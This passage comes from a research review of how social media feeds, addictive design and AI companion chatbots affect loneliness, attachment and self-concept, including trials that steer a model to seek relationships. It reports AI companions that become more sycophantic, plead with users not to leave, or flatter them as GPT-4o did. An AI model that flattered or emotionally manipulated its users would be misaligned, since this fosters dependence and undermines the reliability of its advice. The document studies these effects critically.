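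Longer exposure doesn't seem to produce much larger effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. Some promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and one added reliable news. Taken together, the algorithms reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and participants rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on computers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones, so a platform that changed everyone's feed might achieve more.

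The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from X. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

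The explanation seems to lie in whom people followed. The algorithm showed them posts by conservative activists, and some people began following those activists and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. This helps to explain why earlier experiments that turned off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram found no change in political attitudes. Turning off an algorithm doesn't show how it has already changed people's choices.

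The man might similarly have subscribed to several channels about bad relationships because the feed suggested them. If he then switched to a chronological feed, he could still see the same videos every evening, and they would seem to be his own choice.

Even on X, where the algorithm changed people's minds about issues and whom to listen to, it had no detectable effect on which party they supported. Many Americans regard their party as part of who they are, so party support is the closest thing to a measure of identity in these experiments.

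### Do people see themselves in their feeds?

A feed might influence identity more directly if people treat it as information about themselves. Brown gives the example of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. Spotify also suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic".

Brown sees a possible benefit in what people can learn about themselves from a feed. For Brown, being authentic requires, among other things, acting on desires one endorses on reflection and understanding oneself. People have always learned about themselves from parents and friends, and a feed may detect habits they have never mentioned to anyone.

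But people rarely know why a feed shows them something. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. The system chose them because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Farah doesn't know this and concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, so she starts to avoid her relatives to suppress a trait that she may not have.

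Real users make similar guesses. In 2018, Black Netflix users reported that the service seemed to choose films for them by race. Netflix replied that it didn't ask users their race, but a system can find patterns that correlate with race without being told to. Brown cites several studies, including one of TikTok users by Karizat and colleagues, which found that people invent theories of how their feeds work. These theories are often wrong, and people are similarly poor at judging whether a chatbot's personality profile of them is accurate.

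The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to people deferring to algorithms about their own minds. These algorithms draw conclusions about a person from what similar people do. Doyle argues that someone who simply accepts those conclusions stops deciding for themselves what they believe and want. The argument doesn't cover people who weigh the conclusions alongside their other evidence. Brown points out that House didn't simply accept her recommendations; they prompted a question, which she answered herself. Doyle's objection may therefore apply to someone who looks at their feed and thinks "the algorithm knows me", but not to someone who treats a recommendation as a possibility to consider.

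Brown proposes letting users control what they see and telling them why they see it. If Farah's feed had mentioned her neighbourhood, she wouldn't have misjudged herself. The two aims can conflict, though. If House had chosen every playlist herself, she would probably never have found the one that made her think.

Brown is more critical of how feeds affect people's ability to act on their considered wishes. In an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that Brown cites, 78% of participants set limits on their own screen time that were hard to override, and they kept using them for weeks without being paid to. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Many people evidently use their phones more than they would like to. Because they still wanted, on reflection, to use them less, the experiment is evidence of weak self-control rather than of a changed idea of how to live.

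The examples in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical work, show how a feed could alter someone's self-image, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers could randomly vary the themes of people's feeds and track their self-concept and self-concept clarity. None of the deactivation and re-ranking experiments described here reported either measure.

They also recruited adults. An effect on self-concept clarity is more plausible in adolescents, who are still working out who they are, and results from adults can't rule it out. A correlation between heavy social media use and a less clear sense of self in teenagers wouldn't establish the effect either, because the feeds might have confused them, or they might have gone online because they were already unsure who they were.

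Following the same teenagers over time would help, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. Allcott and colleagues applied such methods to their own data on mood and compared the results with those of their experiment. Comparing different people and comparing the same people over time both gave biased estimates, some of them in the wrong direction. Researchers would need strong reasons to expect these methods to do better for identity.

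### What did the 2026 addiction trials establish?

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported the verdict, which came a day after another in New Mexico. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* put the Los Angeles award at $6 million.

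The companies asked the judge to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. In June the judge refused and left in place the finding that they were liable for harming the woman's health through addictive design, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta then appealed, as Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported in July. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) called Meta "a terrible company" but warned people who welcomed the verdicts to consider what they were supporting.

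The Los Angeles verdict is consistent with the small effects in the experiments. A civil jury decides whether a company is responsible for what happened to one person, while an experiment estimates the average effect on many. Instagram could have seriously harmed this woman even if leaving it would do almost nothing for most users. For the same reason, we can't infer from her case how many other people the platforms have harmed.

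The jury also did not have to decide whether the platforms had changed who she was. Her claim concerned addiction and mental health, and someone can suffer badly from problems with both while keeping the same values and aims. But prolonged illness can disrupt a young person's education, friendships and plans, which can in turn disrupt her sense of who she is. If that happened, the cause could be the hours she lost to the apps, even if no system read her emotions or gave her a false picture of herself.

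## Do AI companions leave people better or worse off?

Talking with an AI companion makes many people feel less lonely for a while. Trials lasting several weeks have found little evidence that this relief leads to better mental health or a fuller social life. They have also found little harm on average, although some participants came to enjoy the chatbot less while growing sadder about losing it.

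De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people talk with a chatbot every day for a week and rate their loneliness before and after each session. Loneliness fell during each day's session, by about 0.20 standard deviations on average. It also declined gradually over the week in a comparison group without the chatbot, so the conversations don't explain that longer trend. But people who had just talked with the chatbot were significantly less lonely than the comparison group on four of the seven days. These figures include only participants who completed the week, so they may leave out people who found the chatbot tiresome.

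*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises these and related experiments. Talking with the chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking with a human stranger. Much of the effect came from feeling heard. People felt the relief again each day, but it didn't accumulate across sessions.

A chatbot compared less favorably with people when researchers waited longer to measure the result. University of British Columbia psychologists randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks, according to the university's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted a fellow first-year they didn't know, some chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, and some wrote one sentence in a journal. Students who chatted with Sam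 reported a less negative mood afterward than those who wrote in the journal. But by day 15, Sam had reduced loneliness no more than the journal had. Only the students who texted a person were less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't be the explanation. Students were more likely to return empathy to a person than to Sam, and the lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. In Fortune (2026), the psychologist Nicholas Epley also says that a chatbot conversation doesn't provide the "sense of being known by another person".

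De Freitas objects that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other friends. The senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, points out that students have many chances to meet people, and that companions might do more for isolated groups such as the elderly. The trial is good evidence that a student should text a classmate, but it provides little evidence about isolated people who have nobody to text.

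### A month with a friendlier chatbot

In spring 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran two larger trials with 3,534 British adults. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trials, which tested what happens when a chatbot behaves as if it wants a personal bond. Such a chatbot jokes, says it has feelings, claims to have had life experiences, gradually reveals more about itself and shows an interest in the relationship. In one trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions a month later.

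The researchers controlled the chatbot's behaviour by changing the numbers inside it. Llama-3.1-70B, the model they used, turns text into long lists of numbers called activations and passes them through a series of layers. At the 31st layer, Kirk and colleagues added another list of numbers, *v*, multiplied by a dose, λ:

new activations = old activations + λ*v*

To find *v*, they used nearly 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a distant one. They adjusted *v* until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made distant replies more likely. They gave each participant one of five versions of the chatbot, with λ set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it was the ordinary model, and at 1 it sought a relationship most strongly.

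Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them. When simulated users asked models to change their manner, for instance to talk like a close friend, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the altered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to talk about their emotional lives or about UK policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two distant ones, averaged over the month.

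| What participants reported | Difference (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (n.s.) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on it for problems and advice | +2.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
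| Positive mood after a conversation | +2.5 |

The differences in lasting health were close to zero. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. Relationship-seeking behaviour changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). The interval for emotional health excludes an average effect as large as the 0.06 that people gained from leaving Facebook for six weeks.

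Everyone in this comparison used a chatbot, so it can't show whether a month with either kind is better than a month with none. To investigate that, Kirk and colleagues compared the month-long trial with the single-session one. People who spent the month discussing policy had better emotional health than those who had a single session. The reported gain is 0.09 standard deviations, although the interval printed beside it, 0.08 to 0.25, suggests a misprint. People who spent the month discussing their own problems were no better off than those who had a single session. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to one trial or the other, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

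In the month-long trial, people randomly assigned to discuss emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a missed opportunity more than a direct harm. Talking about personal matters also raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour did, and that gap widened over the month.

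Participants easily noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, yet its memory didn't affect how much they liked it or how healthy they were. Relationship-seeking versions seemed more personalised even to people whose chatbot remembered nothing. A chatbot may therefore make someone feel understood without having learned much about them.

### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience, which means enjoying it, from wanting it, which means being driven to seek it or keep it going. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave every cigarette and hardly enjoy any. Researchers have used the distinction to explain addiction to drugs and gambling.

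Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points in total, while ratings of the distant ones rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 in total. So more than half of the change came from people warming to the distant chatbots, and the rest came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking ones.

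The main measure of wanting was how strongly people agreed each Friday that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Kirk and colleagues call this sadness separation distress. It rose by nearly 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the relationship-seeking ones, while people felt less understood as the weeks passed. In a healthy friendship, the excitement may also fade, but people usually feel more understood over time.

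To see whether this happened within individuals, the researchers estimated a trend in liking and a trend in sadness for each person.

| | Sadness rose | Sadness fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45% | 14% |
| **Liking fell** | 23% | 18% |

Kirk and colleagues say the 23% of people whose liking fell while their sadness rose fit a "dependency" profile. They estimate that one more person would fit this profile for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant one. The estimate was one more for every 11 when they compared people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot to people who discussed policy with a distant one. Together with the reported odds ratio, this implies that roughly 27% of the first group fit the profile, compared with 18% of the second.

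There is reason to be cautious about the label, because 18% of people who spent a month discussing policy with a cold, formal chatbot fitted the profile, and few would call that companionship. The classification records only whether each trend went up or down, not by how much. The average rise in sadness also came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Someone finishing an evening class might feel the same way, even if the later lessons had been dull.

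The study also included a behavioural test. At the end, participants could leave immediately or stay to say goodbye to the chatbot for no extra pay. After a month, 44% said goodbye. The odds were twice those in the single-session trial, which implies that about 28% said goodbye there. Many people are evidently polite to a chatbot they have used only once, so only part of the 44% can reflect attachment.

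### Why did a middle dose bind people most?

Engagement, attachment, the sense of friendship and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked with moderately relationship-seeking chatbots (λ = 0.5), not with the most strongly relationship-seeking ones. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that asks how a job interview went seems friendly, but one that reminisces about its childhood holidays reminds people that it is only imitating a person.

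An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a peak. Suppose a dose λ of warmth adds 10λ points of attraction, while the sense of fakery subtracts 10λ² points. The net effect is 10λ − 10λ², which is 0 at λ = 0, rises to 2.5 at λ = 0.5 and returns to 0 at λ = 1. A little warmth barely reduces credibility, but each further increase reduces it more than the last. The curves in the trial were less regular.

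A company that adjusted its chatbot by trial and error to keep people coming back would therefore tend to stop at moderate warmth. Moderate warmth is also harder to recognise as a sales technique than a declaration of love. Many ordinary assistants may already be near that point. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28. A third of the people in the month-long trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, far more often through general assistants like ChatGPT than through companion apps.

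Increasing the dose made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though participants experienced a narrower range of λ. Flattery may have been part of what people liked and part of what they later tired of.

Four weeks of short, paid conversations are also much milder than the lonely man's long evenings with his chatbot. The trials included tests of whether the chatbot could influence moral judgments and charitable donations, but Kirk and colleagues are reporting those results separately, so it is still unclear whether people who grew attached became easier to persuade.

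### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Another four-week trial reached similar conclusions about health. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that the team registered its hypotheses in advance and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use of the chatbot.

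None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse results, whichever condition they were in. Those who trusted it more and those who had used companion chatbots before were also more dependent on it at the end of the study.

The link between heavy use and loneliness is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. The researchers assigned the voice and topic at random, but participants chose how long to talk. A break-up in the second week, for example, might have made someone both talk longer and feel lonelier at the end. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't correct for this, because the break-up came later.

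On average, participants were less lonely after the four weeks. The trial had no group that went without AI, so it can't show whether ChatGPT was responsible. People often join a study about loneliness when they are feeling particularly lonely, and many would feel better a month later anyway.

The trial did find a change in where people would turn for help. Participants said at the start and the end whether they would prefer to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*).

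| Assigned conversations | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Impersonal | Little change | Little change |

Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later choices more likely. For example, a person asks a chatbot for help with a tense email, mentions the quarrel behind it, gets a kind reply, and goes straight to the chatbot after the next quarrel. This can happen even if the person isn't using a companion app or looking for company.

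In the UK trials, relationship-seeking behaviour and emotional conversations also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship. Two experiments have now shown that a month of conversation can change what people want from AI, even when it doesn't detectably change their health. This supports the earlier socioaffective alignment argument that an AI can shape the preferences it is meant to satisfy.

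The change in people's stated preferences isn't evidence of manipulation, because they may have learned that the chatbot listens well. People also don't always act on the preferences they state. Shi and colleagues worry that the change will reduce human contact over time, but in the same trial the topic of conversation had no significant effect on how much people reported socialising.

### Why do people who use companions report lower well-being?

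Surveys of existing users are less encouraging than the trials. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people talk with invented characters. They also used 4,664 chat sessions that 237 of the participants had donated. The Stanford-led study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026.

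Only 12% of surveyed users said companionship was their main reason for using the platform, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who came mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users (coefficient −0.48, 95% interval −0.70 to −0.25). The relationship was also negative when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship from users' descriptions or chats. More intense chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being in the survey, so time spent talking doesn't explain the difference.

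Among people who came to the chatbot for companionship, those who disclosed more to it tended to have lower well-being. More intense use was associated with higher well-being among other users but not among companionship seekers, so the gap between the two groups was wider among heavy users. Both patterns were clear when the researchers relied on people's stated main purpose, but were not significant with the other measures of companionship.

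Selection could explain much of the link between companion use and lower well-being. People who feel bad may be more likely to seek out companions, so users would have lower well-being than non-users even if the chatbots helped them. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, with an average well-being of 4, and the other 800 average 6. Companions attract 80 people from each group, or 40% of the lonely and 10% of the rest, and raise each user's well-being by 0.2. Users would then average 5.2 and non-users about 5.7, even though every user benefited.

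The 160 users now average (4.2 + 6.2) ÷ 2 = 5.2. The non-users are 120 lonely people and 720 others, who together average (120 × 4 + 720 × 6) ÷ 840, or about 5.7. In a survey, companion users would appear half a point worse off, even though the companion had improved every user's life.

The study shows signs of this process. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship. When the model accounted for the size of people's social networks but not how intensely they used chatbots, the coefficient for companionship was −0.22, less than half the size of the earlier figure. Zhang and colleagues say that unhappier people may both seek companionship from chatbots and use them more intensely, and that their data can't distinguish this from chatbots harming people.

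Even if selection is at work, the evidence counts against the claim that companions make up for missing friends. If they did, having few friends should have mattered less for people who used chatbots for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no such difference, and their statistical tests favoured the absence of any meaningful one. Following people over time helps show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first, but doesn't settle it. The newsletter writer Lila Metko mentions a long-term study in which seeking social support from chatbots predicted more loneliness later. But a person whose life is about to get lonelier, perhaps because a marriage is failing, may start confiding in a chatbot beforehand.

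### Relief tonight, loneliness next year

A companion could help someone every evening and still leave them worse off if it replaces contact with friends. Suppose a man's loneliness is usually 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. A chat with his companion lowers it by 6 points until morning. Calling a distracted friend would lower it by only 2 points that evening, but each week he keeps up with friends would lower his usual level by 1 point.

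On the first evening, the chatbot helps more than a call would, leaving him at 54 instead of 58. After 20 weeks of chats he still wakes up at 60, but after 20 weeks of calls he would wake up at 40. If he rated the chatbot every evening, he would truthfully report all 140 times that it had helped. The harm in this example comes from chats replacing calls, so it would disappear if he did both.

The invented figures fit some of the evidence. De Freitas found that relief returned each day but didn't build up. Sam improved the mood of the students in Canada, but only contact with each other made them less lonely. Nobody has yet demonstrated the whole process in a trial. In the UK experiment, people's social health didn't suffer, but their conversations lasted only five to ten minutes, which left plenty of time for friends.

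Chatbots built to treat a problem can have lasting benefits. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports on a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth researchers. Participants received daily prompts for 30 days to use it, and tests at four and eight weeks found clinically significant drops in their symptoms. De Freitas also cites a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness companion had better well-being and felt more connected to their university than students without one. In another study he cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves.

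### Are people attached, or addicted?

De Freitas argues that people form real attachments to AI companions. In attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their carers, attachment has four standard signs. People try to stay close to the attachment figure, suffer when separated from it, turn to it for comfort and draw confidence from it to explore the world.

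De Freitas finds evidence for all four signs. In one survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to close friends or anyone else except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. The daily relief from loneliness fits the third sign. He accepts that the evidence for the fourth is weakest, because studies rarely compare a companion's effect on the rest of someone's life with the effect of other kinds of support.

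He also proposes that companions appeal to people's urge to look after others. A user who leaves a companion that claims to be lonely loses a source of comfort and also abandons someone who seems to need them. This could explain why some users keep talking when a companion pleads with them to stay. Researchers could test the idea by checking whether guilt over leaving a companion predicts withdrawal from other people, even after accounting for the comfort the companion gives.

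Sceptics reply that strong feelings about a chatbot don't amount to a disorder. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (2026), a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that addiction to social chatbots is not an official diagnosis. Many of the studies it covers borrowed their criteria from research on gaming, social media or the internet, such as preoccupation, needing more and more of something, and distress without it. These criteria can mislead when applied to relationships, because a person who thinks constantly about a new partner, wants more time together and is miserable apart would meet all three.

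An addiction usually differs from a passion in that it damages the rest of a person's life. Shen (2026), who studied people who describe themselves as addicted to chatbots, acknowledges critics who find too little evidence of such damage, but warns that dismissing the idea of chatbot addiction could leave real problems undiagnosed. Questionnaires that don't ask about damage can produce alarming numbers. In one survey described in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, 76% of about 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence, a category so broad that it probably includes a lot of ordinary use.

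Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked separately for signs of emotional overreliance and visible harm in 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They excluded conversations that consisted only of role-play. Signs of overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the chatbot's judgment, appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and visible harm appeared in 12 (10.5%).

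These rates apply to people willing to share their chats, and they exclude harm that users never mentioned to the chatbot. Most of the histories were also too short to reveal dependence that develops slowly. Of the 63 people in the wider sample whose records had usable dates, half had histories covering less than about two and a half hours.

Even the UK trials' results only partly match addiction. Kirk and colleagues note that larger doses of an addictive substance usually strengthen dependence, whereas their strongest dose put people off. They also found no damage to health on average, so they think heavy use more likely crowds out better activities. Averages from the general population can still miss severe harm to a few vulnerable people, such as the users whose deaths have led to lawsuits.

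### When a companion changes or disappears

In 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, and many users felt that their companion had become someone else. OpenAI provoked a similar reaction in 2025 when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after each change. After both changes, the posts expressed more negativity and sadness and contained more language suggesting poor mental health, with a stronger reaction among Replika users. In both groups, people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for the old version.

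*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, another review, compares the Replika users' grief and anger to withdrawal from an addictive behaviour, but says this isn't a clinical diagnosis. Bereavement would produce many of the same reactions. Reddit posts come from the people who cared enough to write, so they can't show what share of users grieved or for how long.

De Freitas and colleagues tried to distinguish grief from a customer's annoyance by asking Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. Users expected to be about as disappointed over losing their companion as over losing a favourite app, car or game character, but they expected to mourn it more than any of the other technologies. A beloved pet was the only thing they expected to mourn more. These were active users predicting their own feelings, and people often misjudge how a loss will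 affect them. However, Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some former users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, did report grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

A planned ending may be easier. Participants in the UK trials knew that the study would end, were told that the servers would shut down and had a chance to say goodbye. Of those who said goodbye after the month-long trial, only 2% to 3.5% felt more negative towards the chatbot afterwards, except with the coldest version, where 16% did. Their relationships were much shorter than those of most Replika users, and researchers didn't randomly assign different endings, so the trial doesn't prove that a farewell prevents grief.

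People also mourn things that were good for them, so grief over a companion doesn't show that it was harmful. It does show how much a company can affect its users with a single update, though sometimes the update that hurts them also removes a risk. OpenAI had to correct GPT-4o for excessive flattery, and GPT-5 was less sycophantic. Some people who mourned GPT-4o may have missed its flattery, which also made its advice unreliable.

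## Does talking with AI change how people see themselves?

In a 2026 experiment, people described themselves as very slightly more like GPT-4o after chatting with it for about nine minutes. This is the most direct test so far of whether talking with AI can change someone's self-concept, but participants may just have rated themselves more favourably after a pleasant chat. Users of AI companions describe larger changes, most of them welcome, but researchers have hardly begun to check whether any change lasts.

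In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 92 American adults how well each of 20 traits, such as "cheerful", "organized" and "jealous", described them, from 0 to 100%. They randomly assigned half the participants to talk with GPT-4o about personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The other half discussed impersonal topics, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. Afterwards, everyone rated themselves on the same traits.

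The researchers also had GPT-4o rate itself on the 20 traits 100 times and averaged the results. To measure a person's distance from the model, they added up the gaps between the two sets of ratings. Suppose a man calls himself 60% cheerful and 40% nosy. GPT-4o's averages for those traits were about 79% and 17%, so the gaps of 0.19 and 0.23 add 0.42 to his distance. Over all 20 traits, the distance could range from 0 to 20.

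| Topics | Distance before | Distance after | Average fall per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 4.19 | 3.83 | 1.8 points |
| Impersonal | 4.55 | 4.38 | 0.8 points (n.s.) |

A change of 1.8 points per trait is like going from 60% cheerful to about 62%. Of the people who discussed personal topics, 72% said they hadn't noticed any change in how they saw themselves. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the influence is hard to perceive, but few people would notice such a small change even if they were looking for it.

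People's ratings also changed a good deal for other reasons. Across both groups, the second set of ratings differed from the first by 1.57 in total, or nearly 8 points per trait, but the distance from GPT-4o fell by only 0.25. The total change is the sum of the movement towards GPT-4o's ratings and the movement away from them, and the fall in distance is the difference between the two. That means 0.91 of the movement was towards GPT-4o (about 58%) and 0.66 was away from it (about 42%).

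### Did people become more like GPT-4o or just think better of themselves?

Twelve of the 20 traits are flattering and eight are unflattering. GPT-4o gave itself at least 65% on every flattering trait and no more than about 17% on any unflattering one. Most people who rated themselves more favourably the second time would therefore end up closer to GPT-4o's ratings, whether or not its personality had affected them.

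Participants rated themselves more favourably. On average, their ratings fell on all eight unflattering traits, by 3.8 points, with the largest drops for "hot-tempered", "cranky" and "stingy". Their ratings rose on eight of the 12 flattering traits, and by an average of 1.1 points across all 12. These figures combine the two groups.

The two explanations predict opposite changes in people's self-ratings on four flattering traits, on which GPT-4o rated itself clearly lower than people rated themselves. People's self-ratings on these traits should have fallen if they were moving towards the model, but risen if people were feeling better about themselves.

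| Trait | GPT-4o | People before | People after | Moved towards GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affectionate | 65.6% | 69.5% | 68.7% | Yes |
| Loyal | 81.4% | 85.3% | 83.3% | Yes |
| Generous | 65.4% | 70.7% | 71.1% | No |
| Organized | 68.1% | 74.4% | 75.0% | No |

Two ratings fell and two rose, all by 2 points or less, so they don't favour either explanation. A better test would use a chatbot with a less flattering mix of traits, perhaps a generous but cranky one. If people called themselves crankier after talking with it, a good mood couldn't be the reason. Li and colleagues suggest varying the model's traits in future work. They used GPT-4o's default manner because that is how most people encounter a chatbot.

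They also found that people whose ratings moved closer to GPT-4o's enjoyed the conversation more. Their explanation is that becoming more similar to the AI gives people a sense of seeing the world as it does, which they enjoy. But someone who has enjoyed a chat is probably in a better mood, and may rate themselves as more cheerful and less cranky for that reason alone.

### Would a human partner have had the same effect?

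The experiment followed the design of an earlier study by Welker and others, in which people's views of themselves converged after they talked with each other. Izuma and Kakinuma then showed that ratings converge even without a conversation, because people answer less erratically the second time and ratings with less random error tend to be closer together.

Welker, Wheatley and Meyer (2025), in *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma*, tested this by having a new group rate themselves twice, at least a day apart, without talking to anyone. This group's ratings also converged, but those of people who had talked converged more, by 0.28 standard deviations after one conversation and 0.54 over several. Conversation between people therefore seems to affect self-concept, but part of the original effect came from repeating the questionnaire.

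Li and colleagues had no group that only repeated the questionnaire. They argue that their impersonal group serves the same purpose, since it also answered twice and its scores didn't change significantly. This is reasonable, but it means the effect to explain is the difference between the groups, which is about 1 point per trait rather than 1.8. That difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.026).

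GPT-4o's personality may not be responsible for even that one point. The personal topics included people's proudest accomplishments, their most treasured memories and what they were grateful for. Spending nine minutes on such subjects might improve anyone's opinion of themselves, even if they were writing in a diary. The chatbot rarely influenced people by describing them, since only 13 of 1,919 conversational turns mentioned any of the 20 traits.

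The experiment also had no group that discussed the same topics with a human stranger, so it can't show whether GPT-4o changes people's self-concept more or less than another person would. If any friendly stranger could produce the same shift in nine minutes, it would be an ordinary part of social life and weaker support for the warning about AI.

### Are users becoming more alike?

Even if a chatbot influenced each person only as much as a friend does, it could have a different effect on society. Friends have different personalities and influence people in different ways, while one model may influence millions of users in the same way. Li and colleagues warn that this could reduce the variety in how people see themselves.

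As evidence, they compared all 1,035 possible pairs of the 46 people who had discussed personal topics. The average distance between the two people in a pair, about 1.3 points per trait, fell from 5.32 to 5.07. Their statistical test treated each pair as a separate observation and found the fall highly significant.

But the pairs aren't independent, because each person belongs to 45 of them. Suppose one participant with unusual ratings moved 2 units closer to everyone else, or 10 points per trait. The distance in each of that person's 45 pairs would fall by 2, and the average over all 1,035 pairs would fall by 45 × 2 ÷ 1,035, or 0.087. Three such people could account for the whole reported fall even if the other 43 hadn't changed. A sound test would treat the 46 people as the observations, and would probably give a much less certain result.

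Repeating the questionnaire could also have made people's ratings more alike. The researchers tested for growing similarity only in the personal group, so there is no comparison with the people who discussed cats.

Li and colleagues took their last measurement of self-concept right after the conversation. They describe the changes as short-term shifts in state and say it is an open question whether these persist or accumulate.

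### Do people feel closer to a chatbot that resembles them?

A company that wants people to feel close to its chatbot can make the chatbot more like them, without changing how they see themselves. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in three experiments with about 100 people each. Participants talked with two versions of a model, knowing both were AI, and then said how similar, understood and close they had felt.

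In the third experiment, one version of the chatbot matched the participant's scores on the Big Five personality traits and the other had the opposite scores. People felt closer to the similar version, by 0.57 standard deviations, and 64% preferred it. However, it also wrote more positive messages and fewer negative ones. Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable, so the opposite version was usually disagreeable, and many participants may just have preferred the nicer chatbot.

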